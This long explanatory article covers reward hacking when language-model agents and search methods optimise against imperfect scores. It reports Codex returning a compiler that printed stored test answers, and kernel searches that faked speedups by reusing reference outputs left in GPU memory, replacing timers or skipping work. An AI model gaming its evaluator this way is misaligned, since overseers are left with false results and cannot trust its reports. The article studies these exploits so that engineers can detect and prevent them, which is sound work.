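The main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It requires the set of policies to contain an open set, which roughly means some policy together with every policy close enough to it. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same value, they rank all the policies in the set identically. Under these conditions, a proxy is hackable if its ranking differs at all from the true reward's. This also holds for the set of near-optimal policies, because it contains an open set too.

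For example, suppose three designs have true values of 0, 6 and 10, and the proxy scores them 0, 4 and 10. The proxy ranks them correctly. But if a policy may also toss a coin between the worst and best designs, the toss averages 5 on both measures. This is below the middle design's true value but above its proxy score, so the proxy ranks those two options in the wrong order. This makes the proxy hackable, but only because of the coin toss, which no engineer would choose and which a search that delivers one design never considers.

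For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that any true reward has an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't simply copy the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects one condition by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, do not all lie on one line. In the example above, a proxy that ranks the best design first and ties the other two would be unhackable.

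This is less reassuring than it sounds, because building such a proxy requires knowing the true values. Skalse and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a robot that can clean any combination of three equally valuable rooms. Rewarding it for cleaning two specific rooms never ranks a worse plan above a better one. Rewarding it for only one room does, because cleaning that room then scores higher than cleaning the other two.

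The theorem also doesn't show how likely gaming is. Under its definition, a proxy can be gamed if a single misranked pair exists, even if no search would ever find it. Skalse and colleagues call this definition arguably too strict. An engineer can conclude that even a sensible-looking proxy needs checking, but has to measure how many candidates a search can try before gaming starts.

### Measuring the gap as the search goes on

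*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, reports the most direct measurement so far. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprint it in their later paper, *SpecBench*. They ran the same tree search with three leading models of late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. Each search took 100 steps and used only a public score. The team judged the results by a second, private score.

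One set of tasks came from KernelBench, a benchmark for writing faster kernels, the small programs that each run one computation on a graphics processor (GPU). For 43 kernels, the public score was the speed-up of the kernel on its own, and the private score was the training speed of a complete model that used the kernel. The other set was ten scheduling, packing and graph problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming-contest tasks, with a few public test cases and a larger private suite. The team counted a result as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private one did not.

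By that count, 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench were reward hacking. Without any countermeasure, the KernelBench rate was 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex, 81.0% for Gemini and 84.0% for Claude. GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate on KernelBench but the largest average gap between public and private gains.

On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a private gain by 26.4 percentage points after ten search steps, and this gap grew to 57.8 points after 100. The study suggests that early steps capture most of the legitimate gains and later ones increasingly select for the proxy. This pattern matches the second worked example better than the first, in which true value keeps growing.

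These rates overstate gaming as defined here. On ALE-Bench, by the paper's own account, "reward hacking" means overfitting to the public cases. On KernelBench, a kernel can really be faster and still make no difference to a training run if it accounts for only a small part of the running time. Measurement noise could then put the private result just below 1.0, and the study would count the kernel as hacked. Other cases are clear exploits, such as switching off the gradients that training needs or changing the numerical precision for the whole program. The growth from 26.4 to 57.8 points is more informative than the totals, because both figures use the same definition.

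The study also tested self-critique, in which the model reviewed the search history, including code changes and scores, and judged whether the search was exploiting the benchmark. If the answer was yes, later prompts included a warning. The team tried triggering the critique at random after 10%, 15% or 20% of steps, or whenever the public score reached a new best.

| When the model reviewed the search | Reward hacking on KernelBench | Reward hacking on ALE-Bench |
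|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| At each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

The paper concludes that self-critique helps with kernels in a narrow range of settings and does not carry over reliably. Even that may be too generous, because it is hard to see why reviewing 15% of steps should help when 10% and 20% do not, and chance is a plausible explanation. Reviewing each new best candidate makes more sense, but it gave the lowest rate on KernelBench and the highest on ALE-Bench. Self-critique changes what the model proposes but not how candidates are scored, so any gamed candidate that still appears wins as before.

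In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues later tested whether more search would eventually close the gap between scores on visible tests, which check features one at a time, and hidden tests, which combine them. Across 30 large programming tasks, the typical gap never closed during the search, and the worst gaps often grew. In one run, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to write a C compiler. The search first found a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later found and returned a program that recognised the test inputs and printed stored answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

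### What a language model changes

The worked example assumes that 1% of candidates turn out to be exploits by chance. That fits blind mutation fairly well, but the fake compiler is hard to explain that way, because random edits would hardly ever produce it. Codex ran the public test programs through an existing compiler, saved the outputs, and wrote a 2,900-line table to look them up.

A language model with access to the evaluator's code can read it, and it knows from training how people usually write tests and what those tests tend to miss. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues that once models can reason about their own evaluation, exploits become a systematic result of optimisation rather than isolated bugs. The exploit rate *p* in the calculation is then no longer small. If *p* is 10%, the winner is more likely than not to be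 gamed after only seven candidates.

The rate can also rise during the search, because the candidates aren't independent. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) tested how language models search when they don't know the function they are optimising. They gave each model ten random points with their results and asked for five more. In every case, the model's next proposal was closer to the best point so far than to the most recent one. They describe this as greedy search. If the best-scoring candidate exploits a flaw in the score, a model that searches this way is more likely to copy the exploit.

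Redko and colleagues also found that performance depended more on what the models had learned in training than on feedback during the search. Models wrote much worse kernels for unusual input sizes, and stating the size in the prompt made no measurable difference. An exploit that is common in public code might therefore appear among the first proposals, before the search has provided any feedback.

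Knowledge can also reduce gaming. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests, and deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures were programs whose features worked separately but not together. So a better model may exploit one task less often but find a cleverer exploit on another, and an exploit rate measured with one model shouldn't be assumed to hold for the next.

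### Searching less, and what it costs

If true value rises and then falls, the obvious remedy is to stop near the peak. Karwowski and colleagues studied this in small artificial environments, such as grids and random trees, where they knew the true reward. As optimisation increased, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. They derived a stopping rule that requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, a measure of how far the two differ. The rule stops optimisation as soon as going further could reduce some possible true reward within that limit. It prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, because guarding against the worst case also cuts short searches that would have kept improving.

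Khalaf and colleagues instead locate the peak from data. Let *r*(*u*) be the average true value of candidates at score percentile *u*, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. The best of *n* independent candidates has a percentile with density *n**u*ⁿ⁻¹, so its expected true value is

*f*(*n*) = ∫₀¹ *r*(*u*) · *n**u*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u*.

The engineer estimates *r*(*u*) by running the expensive, trustworthy test on some candidates, then picks the *n* that maximises *f*(*n*). Most of these tests should go to high-scoring candidates, because *f*(*n*) depends almost entirely on the top percentiles when *n* is large.

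Khalaf and colleagues state that *f* has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. This holds if *r*(*u*) itself turns at most once, but not in general. Suppose candidates are worth 1 if they score between the 60th and 80th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The expected value of the top-scoring candidate rises to 0.30 with three candidates, falls to about 0.03 with 25, and reaches 0.63 with 1,000. A search whose results have started to get worse may therefore improve again with more candidates.

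Another option is to keep searching but choose less greedily. Khalaf and colleagues pick candidate *i* with probability proportional to e^(λ*Sᵢ*), where *Sᵢ* is its proxy score. A small λ makes the choice nearly random, and a large λ nearly always picks the top score. In a simulation where the proxy was wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than always picking the top score, from around 50 samples onward. Setting λ also requires some true scores.

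A cruder version is to pick at random from the top tenth. In the worked example with 1,000 candidates, about ten of the top 100 are gamed. Nine times out of ten the pick is not gamed and is worth about 1.27, so the method yields about 1.15 on average. Stopping at 23 candidates yields 1.08. Both are much better than taking the top scorer, which is worthless, but they yield only about half of the 2.29 that would come from removing the exploits and keeping the best remaining candidate.

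Random choice also fails if the cut-off is too strict. With the same 1,000 candidates, almost all of the top 1% are gamed. The theorem on heavy-tailed errors applies here too, because it covers everything above a threshold, not just the best candidate.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tries to keep the benefit of a larger search by subtracting a penalty from the score of unfamiliar candidates. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-*n* selection rose and then fell as the search grew, but it kept improving with the penalty. The penalty is a risk for an engineer looking for new designs, because it would count against any good shape that nobody had tried before as well as against the bracket's thin neck.

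How much a search loses by stopping early depends on the score. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one agent rewrote the code of another over 100 steps. The rewritten agent saw public scores while it worked on its tasks, but the search kept a rewrite only if the agent's results improved on private data. It kept seven rewrites, the last two at steps 63 and 85, so stopping at step 50 would have lost both. Those two improved results on the private data, but on four outside benchmarks the final agent did better than the version from step 47 on two and worse on the other two.

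In that search, the rate of reward hacking on kernel tasks not used for selection fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85. The test had only 38 cases, so the drop from 39% to 32% is a difference of three cases. Even so, the contrast with the ICLR study suggests that a long search is dangerous mainly when it selects on a score that the candidates can see and exploit.

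The exploit rate in a sample of unselected proposals can help to set a safe number of candidates, but only for short searches. If a sample of 300 proposals contains no exploits, the true rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate one such sample in twenty would contain none. A 1% rate is tolerable in a search with five candidates, but a search with 1,000 would almost certainly include an exploit. To keep the risk of a gamed winner below 5% among 1,000 candidates, the exploit rate has to be below about one in 20,000, and confirming that would take a sample of nearly 60,000 proposals with no exploits. Running the long search and examining the few top candidates takes far less work.

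## Checking designs scored by a physics simulator

Checking a top-scoring physical design means finding out what the simulator left out and whether the omission raised the design's score. Brenner and colleagues had to do this repeatedly in their study of solar structures. Their search found three kinds of exploit, and they changed the evaluator to stop each one.

### Floating panels and slivers

A flat solar panel faces straight up all day, so it collects little energy while the sun is low. At seven in the morning on the summer solstice in Boston, it catches about a third of the direct light it would if it faced the sun. In 2012 Bernardi and colleagues proposed arranging panels in three-dimensional structures instead. Their "open cube" has panels on its floor and four walls.

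Brenner and colleagues gave the 2012 paper to Antigravity, Google's coding agent, and asked it to reproduce the main results. Antigravity found the original simulation code, got it working again and identified several small errors, which the team corrected. ERA, the tree search described earlier, then wrote programs that each output a structure as a list of triangular panels. The score was the energy the structure would collect in Boston on 21 June 2011.

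The simulator repeats four steps for every six minutes of daylight:

1. It calculates the direction of the sun.
2. It divides each panel into small cells and traces a ray from the centre of each cell towards the sun. If the ray hits another panel, the cell is in shadow.
3. It adds up the power from the lit cells.
4. It follows reflected light for one bounce, in case another panel absorbs it.

A fully lit panel of area *A* produces

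*P* = *η* · *T*(*θ*) · *I* · cos *θ* · *A*,

where *θ* is the angle between the sunlight and a line perpendicular to the panel, *I* is the strength of direct sunlight, *T*(*θ*) is the share that gets through the panel's cover, and *η* is the cells' efficiency, set at 12%. The structure had to fit inside a box. In the final searches, its total panel area could be at most 3, 5 or 20 times the area of the base. The simulator had no model of weight, wiring losses or diffuse light from the sky.

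The first search produced designs that scored about four times as much as a flat panel. In one, panels floated in mid-air so that light could pass underneath. Antigravity identified the problem and proposed a connectivity check. It starts from the panels that touch the ground, moves to every panel that shares a corner with one already reached, and continues until it can reach no more. If any panel has not been reached, part of the structure is floating and the design receives a heavy penalty.

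ERA then got high scores from slivers less than a millimetre across and from stacks of panels that almost touched. The gaps were too small for the ray tracer's arithmetic, so rays passed through solid panels and several panels could absorb the same sunlight. The team added a penalty for overlapping panels. The search also placed panels outside the box, where nothing shaded them, so the evaluator now rejects any design that crosses the boundary.

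The team turned this into a routine. ERA searches for designs and the simulator scores them. Antigravity and a human expert then inspect the designs for violations of physics, Antigravity patches the simulator or adds a constraint, and ERA searches again.

### The gain before and after patching

The winning design with five times the base area is a cavity open to the south, with a dividing wall down the middle. It uses no more panel area than the open cube and collects 2.9% more energy.

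| Design | Panel area, relative to base | Daily energy (mW·h) | Relative to flat panel | Relative to open cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1,012.3 | 1.00× | −55% |
| Open cube (2012) | 5 | 2,265.3 | 2.24× | 0 |
| First search, with floating panels | not stated | about 4,050 | about 4× | about +79% |
| "High table", after patching | at most 3 | 2,011.8 | 1.99× | −11% |
| South-facing cavity, after patching | at most 5 | 2,330.5 | 2.30× | +2.9% |
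| "Tilted waffle", after patching | at most 20 | 2,314.1 | 2.29× | +2.2% |

The gamed design's gain over the cube was less than 4% of its apparent gain. The high table may be the more useful result, since it collects 89% of the cube's energy with 40% less panel area.

A short calculation would have exposed the first winner without anyone looking at its shape. A structure can't absorb more direct sunlight than enters the box around it. If the box has a square base of side *s* and a height *h*, and a unit vector (*x*, *y*, *z*) points towards the sun, with *z* upwards, sunlight enters through an effective area of

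*s*²*z* + *sh*(|*x*| + |*y*|).

The search's prompt allowed designs to fill a box as tall as it is wide. The simulator's formula for sunlight, summed over the day with no reflection losses, gives an upper limit of about 2,600 mW·h for such a box, or 2.6 times the flat panel's output. A score of four times the flat panel's is therefore impossible inside that box, even if panels float. If the first search used the same box, its winning score must also have included light that was counted twice or collected outside the box. The south-facing cavity reaches about 90% of the limit, so later searches can improve on it only slightly.

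The 2.9% margin over the cube is small compared with other uncertainties. Loosening a limit can't make the best possible design worse, yet the best design ERA found under the limit of 20 scored 0.7% lower than the best it found under the limit of 5. Brenner and colleagues attribute this to panels shading each other in a crowded structure, but it also shows that a single search can miss the best available design by at least a quarter of the 2.9% margin.

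### What "eliminated" can mean

Neither Antigravity nor the human expert recognised an exploit in the paper's final designs, but this doesn't establish that the designs were found "with reward-hacking eliminated", as the paper describes them. They noticed the earlier exploits because the designs looked absurd or scored far too well. The remaining gain is about 3%, and an exploit of that size would be much harder to notice.

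The connectivity patch removed floating panels, but it does not test whether a structure can stand up. It still accepts a panel that touches the rest of the structure at a single corner, even though a strong wind might tear the panel off.

Even if inspecting all 200 candidates in one of the final searches revealed no exploits, the true exploit rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) offers some evidence from outside engineering, where language models searched for loopholes in simulated regulations. When the experimenters had planted the loopholes, the models soon ran out of new ones, but with realistic regulations, they kept finding more after each fix as training continued. A physics simulator is probably closer to the realistic regulations, because nobody planted its gaps or knows how many there are.

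Stronger claims need evidence that doesn't depend on someone noticing how a design exploits the simulator. A physical limit, such as the energy ceiling, rules out any score that violates it, however the design achieved that score. A second simulator with different approximations can expose errors specific to the first, which is why Starostina and colleagues checked their stent in an independent, more detailed model. Building and testing the design covers all the physical effects together, including those nobody thought of.

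Brenner and colleagues report no physical prototype, although the 2012 study did include experiments. Their results cover one simulated day of direct sunlight. The published energies fit a model about 3.5 centimetres wide. The problem statement describes a 20-metre box, which would collect hundreds of kilowatt-hours. The difference in size doesn't affect the energy ratios between valid designs, because light and shadow work the same way at any scale, but it does affect how hard the structure would be to build. They present the study as a way to generate hypotheses, which is a fair description of the 2.9% result.

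### A checklist of gaps

An engineer can list many of a simulator's gaps before the search starts. *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) observes that experts usually can't say with confidence where the best design lies, but can say which physics a simple model omits and in which regions that physics matters more. A search is likely to move towards those regions if the missing physics would have lowered the score there.

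| Gap in the simulator | What a search does with it | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Support and assembly | Puts parts where nothing holds them or no tool can reach | Apply the structure's own weight and wind loads; write down an assembly order |
| Mesh and time step | Creates features too small, or motions too fast, for the simulator to register | Halve the cell size and time step, then rescore both the new and the old design |
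| Boundary conditions | Relies on perfectly rigid supports or one exact load | Give the supports a realistic stiffness; tilt and move the load |
| Material limits | Exceeds the stress, temperature or efficiency that real materials allow | Compare the extreme values with material data; list every variable at its limit |
| Manufacturing tolerance | Finds a narrow peak that a small error in size destroys | Rescore many copies with dimensions varied by what the workshop can achieve |

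*Mesh and time step.* A simulator can miss parts that move too fast, as well as parts that are too small, like the solar slivers. If a part moves at 50 metres per second and the simulator checks for collisions every millisecond, the part travels 50 millimetres between checks and can pass through a 10-millimetre wall.

Each refinement of the mesh should change the score less than the one before. If halving the cell size changes the score by 8% and halving it again changes it by 2%, the score is settling. If the second change is as large as the first, the score depends on the mesh and can't yet be used to compare designs. Stress at a perfectly sharp inner corner never settles in a simple elastic model, because the calculated value keeps rising as the cells shrink. This rise doesn't show on a coarse mesh, so a search that uses one to minimise weight can leave sharp corners where a real part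 would crack.

*Boundary conditions.* A search that tests pillars only under a load pushing straight down might choose one 400 millimetres tall and 20 millimetres square, fixed at the bottom and free at the top. If the load tilts by five degrees, its sideways component is less than 9% of the total, but it bends the pillar and raises the highest stress more than elevenfold. This weakness doesn't show up in the original simulation because the load there never tilts.

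A model can omit costs as easily as physics. In *AutoEnergyDesign* (Buonanno, Fabozzi and Valenti, 2026), an LLM agent chose the heating, cooling and power equipment for an office building in southern Italy. The simulator calculated the cost over 25 years, but equipment prices did not depend on efficiency. The best design therefore used the highest efficiencies allowed, as the paper acknowledges. The agent did nothing wrong, but a buyer who has to pay more for efficient equipment might need a different system. A list of the variables that reached their limits would point to the missing link between price and efficiency.

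The same simulator repeats the first year's running costs for 25 years, with no wear, no growth in demand and no change in energy prices. The best design was only 0.23% cheaper than the best one from a simple evolutionary search. The comparison between the two search methods is valid because both used the same simulator, but the omitted effects could easily outweigh this difference in a real building.

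Buonanno and colleagues did prevent a more dangerous exploit, in which a design achieves the lowest cost by leaving the building cold. Their simulator adds €1,000 to a design's cost for every kilowatt-hour of unmet demand and rejects any design that leaves demand unmet. The default design, a single undersized heat pump, had a penalised cost of about €977 million, compared with about €3.5 million for the best designs.

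To check whether a design tolerates manufacturing errors, an engineer can score a hundred copies with random errors in the angles and spacing, and use their average or worst score instead of the perfect version's. This matters for the solar study's tilted waffle, whose channels are about 20 times as deep as they are wide and accept light from a range of only a few degrees. Walls that lean by three degrees would block the straight path to the bottom, since the arctangent of 1/20 is 2.9 degrees.

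The size of these variations has to be chosen carefully. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work on physical systems, describes DrEureka, a project in which a language model chose how much to vary friction and other properties while a robot's controller trained in simulation. When the model had no prior information about sensible ranges, 15 of the 16 configurations it proposed led to jerky or unsafe movement on the real robot.

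Looking at the winning design also helps. The survey reports another experiment in which language models wrote the reward functions for simulated humanoids that had to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 resulting controllers earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and two human raters judged all nine unnatural. Inspection works well for walking because people know what walking should look like, but less well for a stent or an antenna, where a good design may look as strange as a gamed one.

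### How optimisers exploit learned surrogates

When a single simulation takes hours, engineers often replace the simulator during the search with a *surrogate model*, a fast approximation usually trained on past simulations. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), a collection of aerodynamic design tasks, reports that a full airflow simulation of a car takes 90 processor-hours, while its surrogate takes 0.02.

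The surrogate also adds a source of error. *HFORD* (2026), a paper on tiny inductors for radio chips, calls it an "optimization illusion". Let *f* be the full simulator, *f̂* the surrogate and *J* a measure of how far a design's behaviour is from the target. The search finds the design *x̂* that makes *J*(*f̂*(*x̂*)) as small as possible, often close to zero, but when the engineers run the full simulation, *J*(*f*(*x̂*)) is large.

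This can happen even if the surrogate passed a test on designs left out of its training. Those designs normally come from the same collection as the training data, so the test measures accuracy where data are plentiful. An optimiser can search outside that region, and when there are many variables, most possible designs lie outside it. For example, if the data cover the middle 90% of the range of each of 18 variables, they cover at most 0.9¹⁸, or 15%, of the possible combinations. The surrogate has no training data for the rest, and a search for the highest score will tend to find designs that it overrates.

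In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) optimised a small glider's wing together with its flight path, using a conventional gradient-based optimiser rather than an LLM. Their surrogate, NeuralFoil, was trained on simulations from XFoil, an established program for wing sections, and ran about a thousand times faster than XFoil. NeuralFoil also returns a confidence between 0 and 1, which falls for shapes and flight conditions unlike its training data. The team normally required a confidence of at least 0.6 wherever the glider flew.

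In a test on a glider design task, removing the requirement to land in a short distance lowered the predicted cost from 192 to 160, an apparent improvement of 17%. The surrogate's confidence fell from 0.97 to almost zero. The new wing section was a third as thick as it was long, and its upper surface crossed its lower one, so nobody could have built it. XFoil failed to produce a result at 92% of the flight conditions near the glider's path. At the others, the surrogate's median error was 13%, compared with 3.5% when the requirement was in place.

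XFoil failed at most of those conditions, so the wing's true performance there is unknown. An evaluator should treat a missing result as a failed design. Otherwise, the search can be rewarded for designs that make the checker fail, as well as for designs that exploit the surrogate's errors.

LLM-driven searches have the same problem. When Fazliani and colleagues asked several classical and LLM-driven optimisers to reduce a car's drag, all of them produced cars with very low reported drag and unrealistic, drooping rear ends. They think the optimisers probably exploited the surrogate, and they recommend requiring a minimum ground clearance at the rear. A low tail might also really reduce drag, in which case the main fault is the lack of a clearance rule. Nobody can tell how much each contributed without a full simulation, which the benchmark can't run for new cars because the makers of its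 training data ran their 12,000 simulations under a restricted licence.

For wing sections, Fazliani and colleagues compared the surrogate with XFoil. The error stayed below 3% for the best designs when the task was to minimise drag over several flight conditions. When the score was the ratio of lift to drag, the error reached about 9% for the best design and 18% for some others. Ratios can magnify errors. If the surrogate overestimates lift by 5% and underestimates drag by 5%, the ratio comes out 10.5% too high.

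New simulations of the designs a search proposes can correct a surrogate's errors. In *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026), a surrogate trained on other types of car had an average drag error of 14.88% on a family of saloons. The system detected that the saloons differed from the training data and adapted the surrogate before optimising. Full simulation confirmed that the winning design reduced drag by 7.43%, and the adapted surrogate's prediction for it was within 2.28% of the simulated value. The original error was about twice the size of the gain, so a search with the unadapted surrogate could have reported an improvement where there was none.

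Disagreement between a surrogate and a simulator can have causes other than exploitation. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs* (2026) traces most of its largest discrepancies to solutions near or beyond the edge of the training data. In one case, however, the search with the surrogate had also settled on a different local optimum. To separate the two causes, an engineer can run the full simulator on the best design found with the surrogate. If the simulator's score matches the surrogate's, the surrogate is accurate for that design and the search only found a different optimum.

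Comparing the best designs from early and late rounds also works for surrogates. In *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026), the team saved the best candidate from every round and later ran the full simulator on all of them. This can show roughly when a search left the region where the surrogate is reliable.

### Testing the evaluator without a model

The checks so far start with a suspicious winning design. An engineer can also test the score before starting the search, by submitting designs that take no skill to produce. If one of them does well, the score doesn't measure what it should.

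*NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026) applies this approach to an environment in which LLM agents design neutron instruments, which direct beams of neutrons at materials to study their structure. McStas, an established program, traces simulated neutrons through each design. No LLM judges the result, but Ding and Do still found nine faults in their rewards and tasks.

One instrument sends a neutron beam through two pinholes to a sample, which scatters some of the neutrons onto a detector. A small block called the beamstop catches the neutrons that go straight through. The score was the number of scattered neutrons the detector recorded. Opening both pinholes as far as possible let the direct beam spill around the beamstop, and the detector counted it as signal. This single setting, chosen without any model, passed 8 of 25 test tasks and scored 11,992 times the target on one of them.

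The leak had also affected the targets, which Ding and Do had set with an automatic search for good designs. Of the 35 stored optima, 22 turned out to be leaking designs. An upper limit on the width of the recorded pattern didn't help, because the leaking beam makes the pattern narrower. Ding and Do now check the geometry for a direct path around the beamstop before running the simulation.

From these failures they developed a gate that every family of tasks has to pass. It tries three kinds of answer that need no model:

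- one fixed design, submitted to every task;
- simple rules that take numbers from the task description;
- the correct solution to each task, submitted to all the others.

Ding and Do reject a task family if a rule that copies from the description succeeds, or if the best fixed design might pass more than 20% of the tasks once they allow for sampling error. Four of their own task designs turned out to be unsound, although one predated this check and another passed it.

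| Task design | What went wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron guide, first version | Targets came from a deliberately poor baseline, so untrained models passed 80–93% of tasks | Discarded |
| Neutron guide, repaired | Copying two limits from the task description passed 96.3% | Discarded |
| Pinhole instrument | A simple rule based on the description passed 56% | Kept for evaluation only |
| Curved guide, first version | In about a quarter of tasks, any sufficiently transparent design passed | Discarded |

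Training on the repaired guide's reward raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, from 18.0% to 98.7%. This result looks convincing but is worthless, because the copying rule did almost as well. In a direct comparison on 150 tasks, the trained model passed 149 and the copying rule passed 147.

Weak probes can give false reassurance. When Ding and Do tried only five values of each parameter for the pinhole instrument, the best fixed design they found passed 12% of tasks. The true best lay between those values and passed 51%. The curved guide got past the gate because no single design passed more than 10.7% of its tasks, although a class of similar designs together solved a quarter of them. Ding and Do found this by examining the designs used in successful attempts, and they leave an automatic test for such classes as an open problem.

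They also use a physical ceiling like the one for the solar box. Passive optics can't concentrate neutrons beyond a certain density, so the intensity at a detector satisfies

*I* ≤ Φ · *A* · Ω · Δλ,

where Φ is the brightness of the source, *A* the detector's area, Ω the range of directions it accepts and Δλ the range of wavelengths. The evaluator rejects anything more than 10% above this limit. Random error can trigger a false alarm, as happened with a legitimate design that read 1.14 times the limit when the detector had counted only 250 simulated neutrons. With ten times as many rays in the simulation, it read 0.99.

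For training, Ding and Do replaced the goal of "as much as possible" with a specific target. The agent has to reproduce the beam width and spread of a hidden design to within 5%, so inflating the intensity earns no reward. The best fixed design passes 4.0% of these tasks. Training raised Qwen3-8B's pass rate from 11.3% to 76.7%, which is much better evidence of skill than the earlier 98.7%. When the team re-scored the 230 successful designs with three new sets of random neutrons, 80% passed every time and 5% failed every time. The simulation still leaves out gravity, background radiation and detector imperfections, and none of the probes can show how much these would affect a real instrument's performance.

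## Checking programs scored by their speed

An engineer can measure a program's speed by running it on its target hardware, without a simulator. This removes errors in simulated physics, but the scoring software can still have flaws that a language model can exploit. Most published cases of this kind of reward hacking involve GPU kernels.

### How a kernel gets its score

The 250 tasks in KernelBench are short programs in PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks. The model has to replace each one with a faster version in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for GPUs. The evaluator then takes four steps:

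1. It runs the PyTorch version, called the reference, on random inputs and keeps the output.
2. It runs the candidate on the same inputs and compares the two outputs number by number.
3. If they agree, it times both programs over many runs.
4. It divides the reference's time by the candidate's. The result is the speedup.

The comparison has to allow small differences, because computers round after every operation, and adding the same numbers in another order changes the last digits. A typical rule accepts an output *y* if

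|*y* − *y*_ref| ≤ *a* + *r* · |*y*_ref|,

where *y*_ref is the reference's number and *a* and *r* are the tolerances. If both are 0.001, a reference value of 2 allows an error of 0.003.

Programs that run on a GPU are hard to time accurately. A GPU works through a queue of jobs, called a stream, while the main program carries on, so the evaluator must wait for the queue to empty before it stops the clock. The first few runs are usually slow, and data left in fast memory by one run can speed up the next. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from NVIDIA, uses three rounds of ten warm-up runs and 50 timed runs. It clears the fast memory before each timed run and locks the processor's clock rate.

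Sometimes the test set-up, rather than the candidate program, causes a false speed measurement. Steven Arellano, writing for the start-up Wafer, needed 27 experiments to trace one such error, which took three lines of code to fix. Arellano considers errors most dangerous when they are large enough to change the ranking but small enough to go unnoticed.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary search in which language models rewrite kernels. The company said its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. Lange and co-authors at Sakana released the kernels with their report, so outsiders could run them and soon found that one with a listed speedup of 150 times was three times slower than the original. The newsletter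 Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user with noticing that the search had exploited the evaluator's handling of memory.

The fault arose because the evaluator ran the reference immediately before the candidate. When a program frees a block of GPU memory, the system can give the same block to the next program without wiping it. The empty array the candidate requested for its output could therefore already contain the reference's correct answers. A kernel that filled only part of the array, or wrote nothing to it, then passed the comparison, and its running time was short because it had done little or no work.

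*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes the same fault in KernelBench and fixes it by running the candidate before the reference. Another fix is to keep the reference's output in memory until the comparison is over, so that the system can't reallocate it. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (November 2026) still lists this among its safeguards.

Sakana apologised, said it had made the evaluator more robust, and promised to revise its paper. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a summary of a Nikkei Asia report, gives Ha's preliminary estimate of the real gain as "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or 1.1 to 2 times as fast.

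Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revised work, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in September 2025. They ran a new version of the search on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13. The average fell to 1.49 after they removed nearly 90 tasks they considered flawed, most of them because an LLM judged the reference program itself to be wasteful. The drop therefore reflects weak references as well as gaming.

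An outside review of the original kernels found an even lower speedup. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, searched Sakana's archive for a legitimate kernel for each of 59 tasks. They had an LLM review 450 candidates and found acceptable kernels for 52 of the tasks. These kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 1.13 by Sakana's own timings.

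### Five things an evaluator can miss

The many kinds of exploit in this field stem from a few measurement faults. *SOL-ExecBench* has 235 tasks drawn from 124 AI models. Lin, Modi and colleagues rejected 589 (14.5%) of the roughly 4,000 kernels that AI agents had submitted to it for reward hacking. The table groups their categories of exploit by what the evaluator failed to detect.

| What the evaluator failed to see | What the kernel does | Share of submissions | Check |
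|---|---|---|---|
| Work not done | Skips a step, or stops computing once it has passed the correctness test | under 1% | Repeat the correctness test with new random inputs |
| Work outside the timed interval | Moves the computation to a queue or thread that the clock does not cover | at least 2.5% | Wait for all queues to empty; count the threads |
| Stored answers | Saves the result during the correctness test and returns it during timing | 1.6% | Move the inputs to new memory addresses for every run |
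| Lower precision | Uses 16-bit arithmetic where the task asks for 32-bit | 6.4% | Tighten the tolerance |
| An altered timer | Replaces the function that reports the elapsed time | 3.3% | Compare the timing functions before and after the run |

Lower precision accounts for 259 of the 589 rejections, and many engineers would call some of those kernels legitimate. Without those 259, the rate is about 8%. The count could also be too low, because it includes only what the runtime checks and an LLM judge detected. Some submissions contained precompiled machine code as text, which keeps a reviewer from reading what the kernel does.

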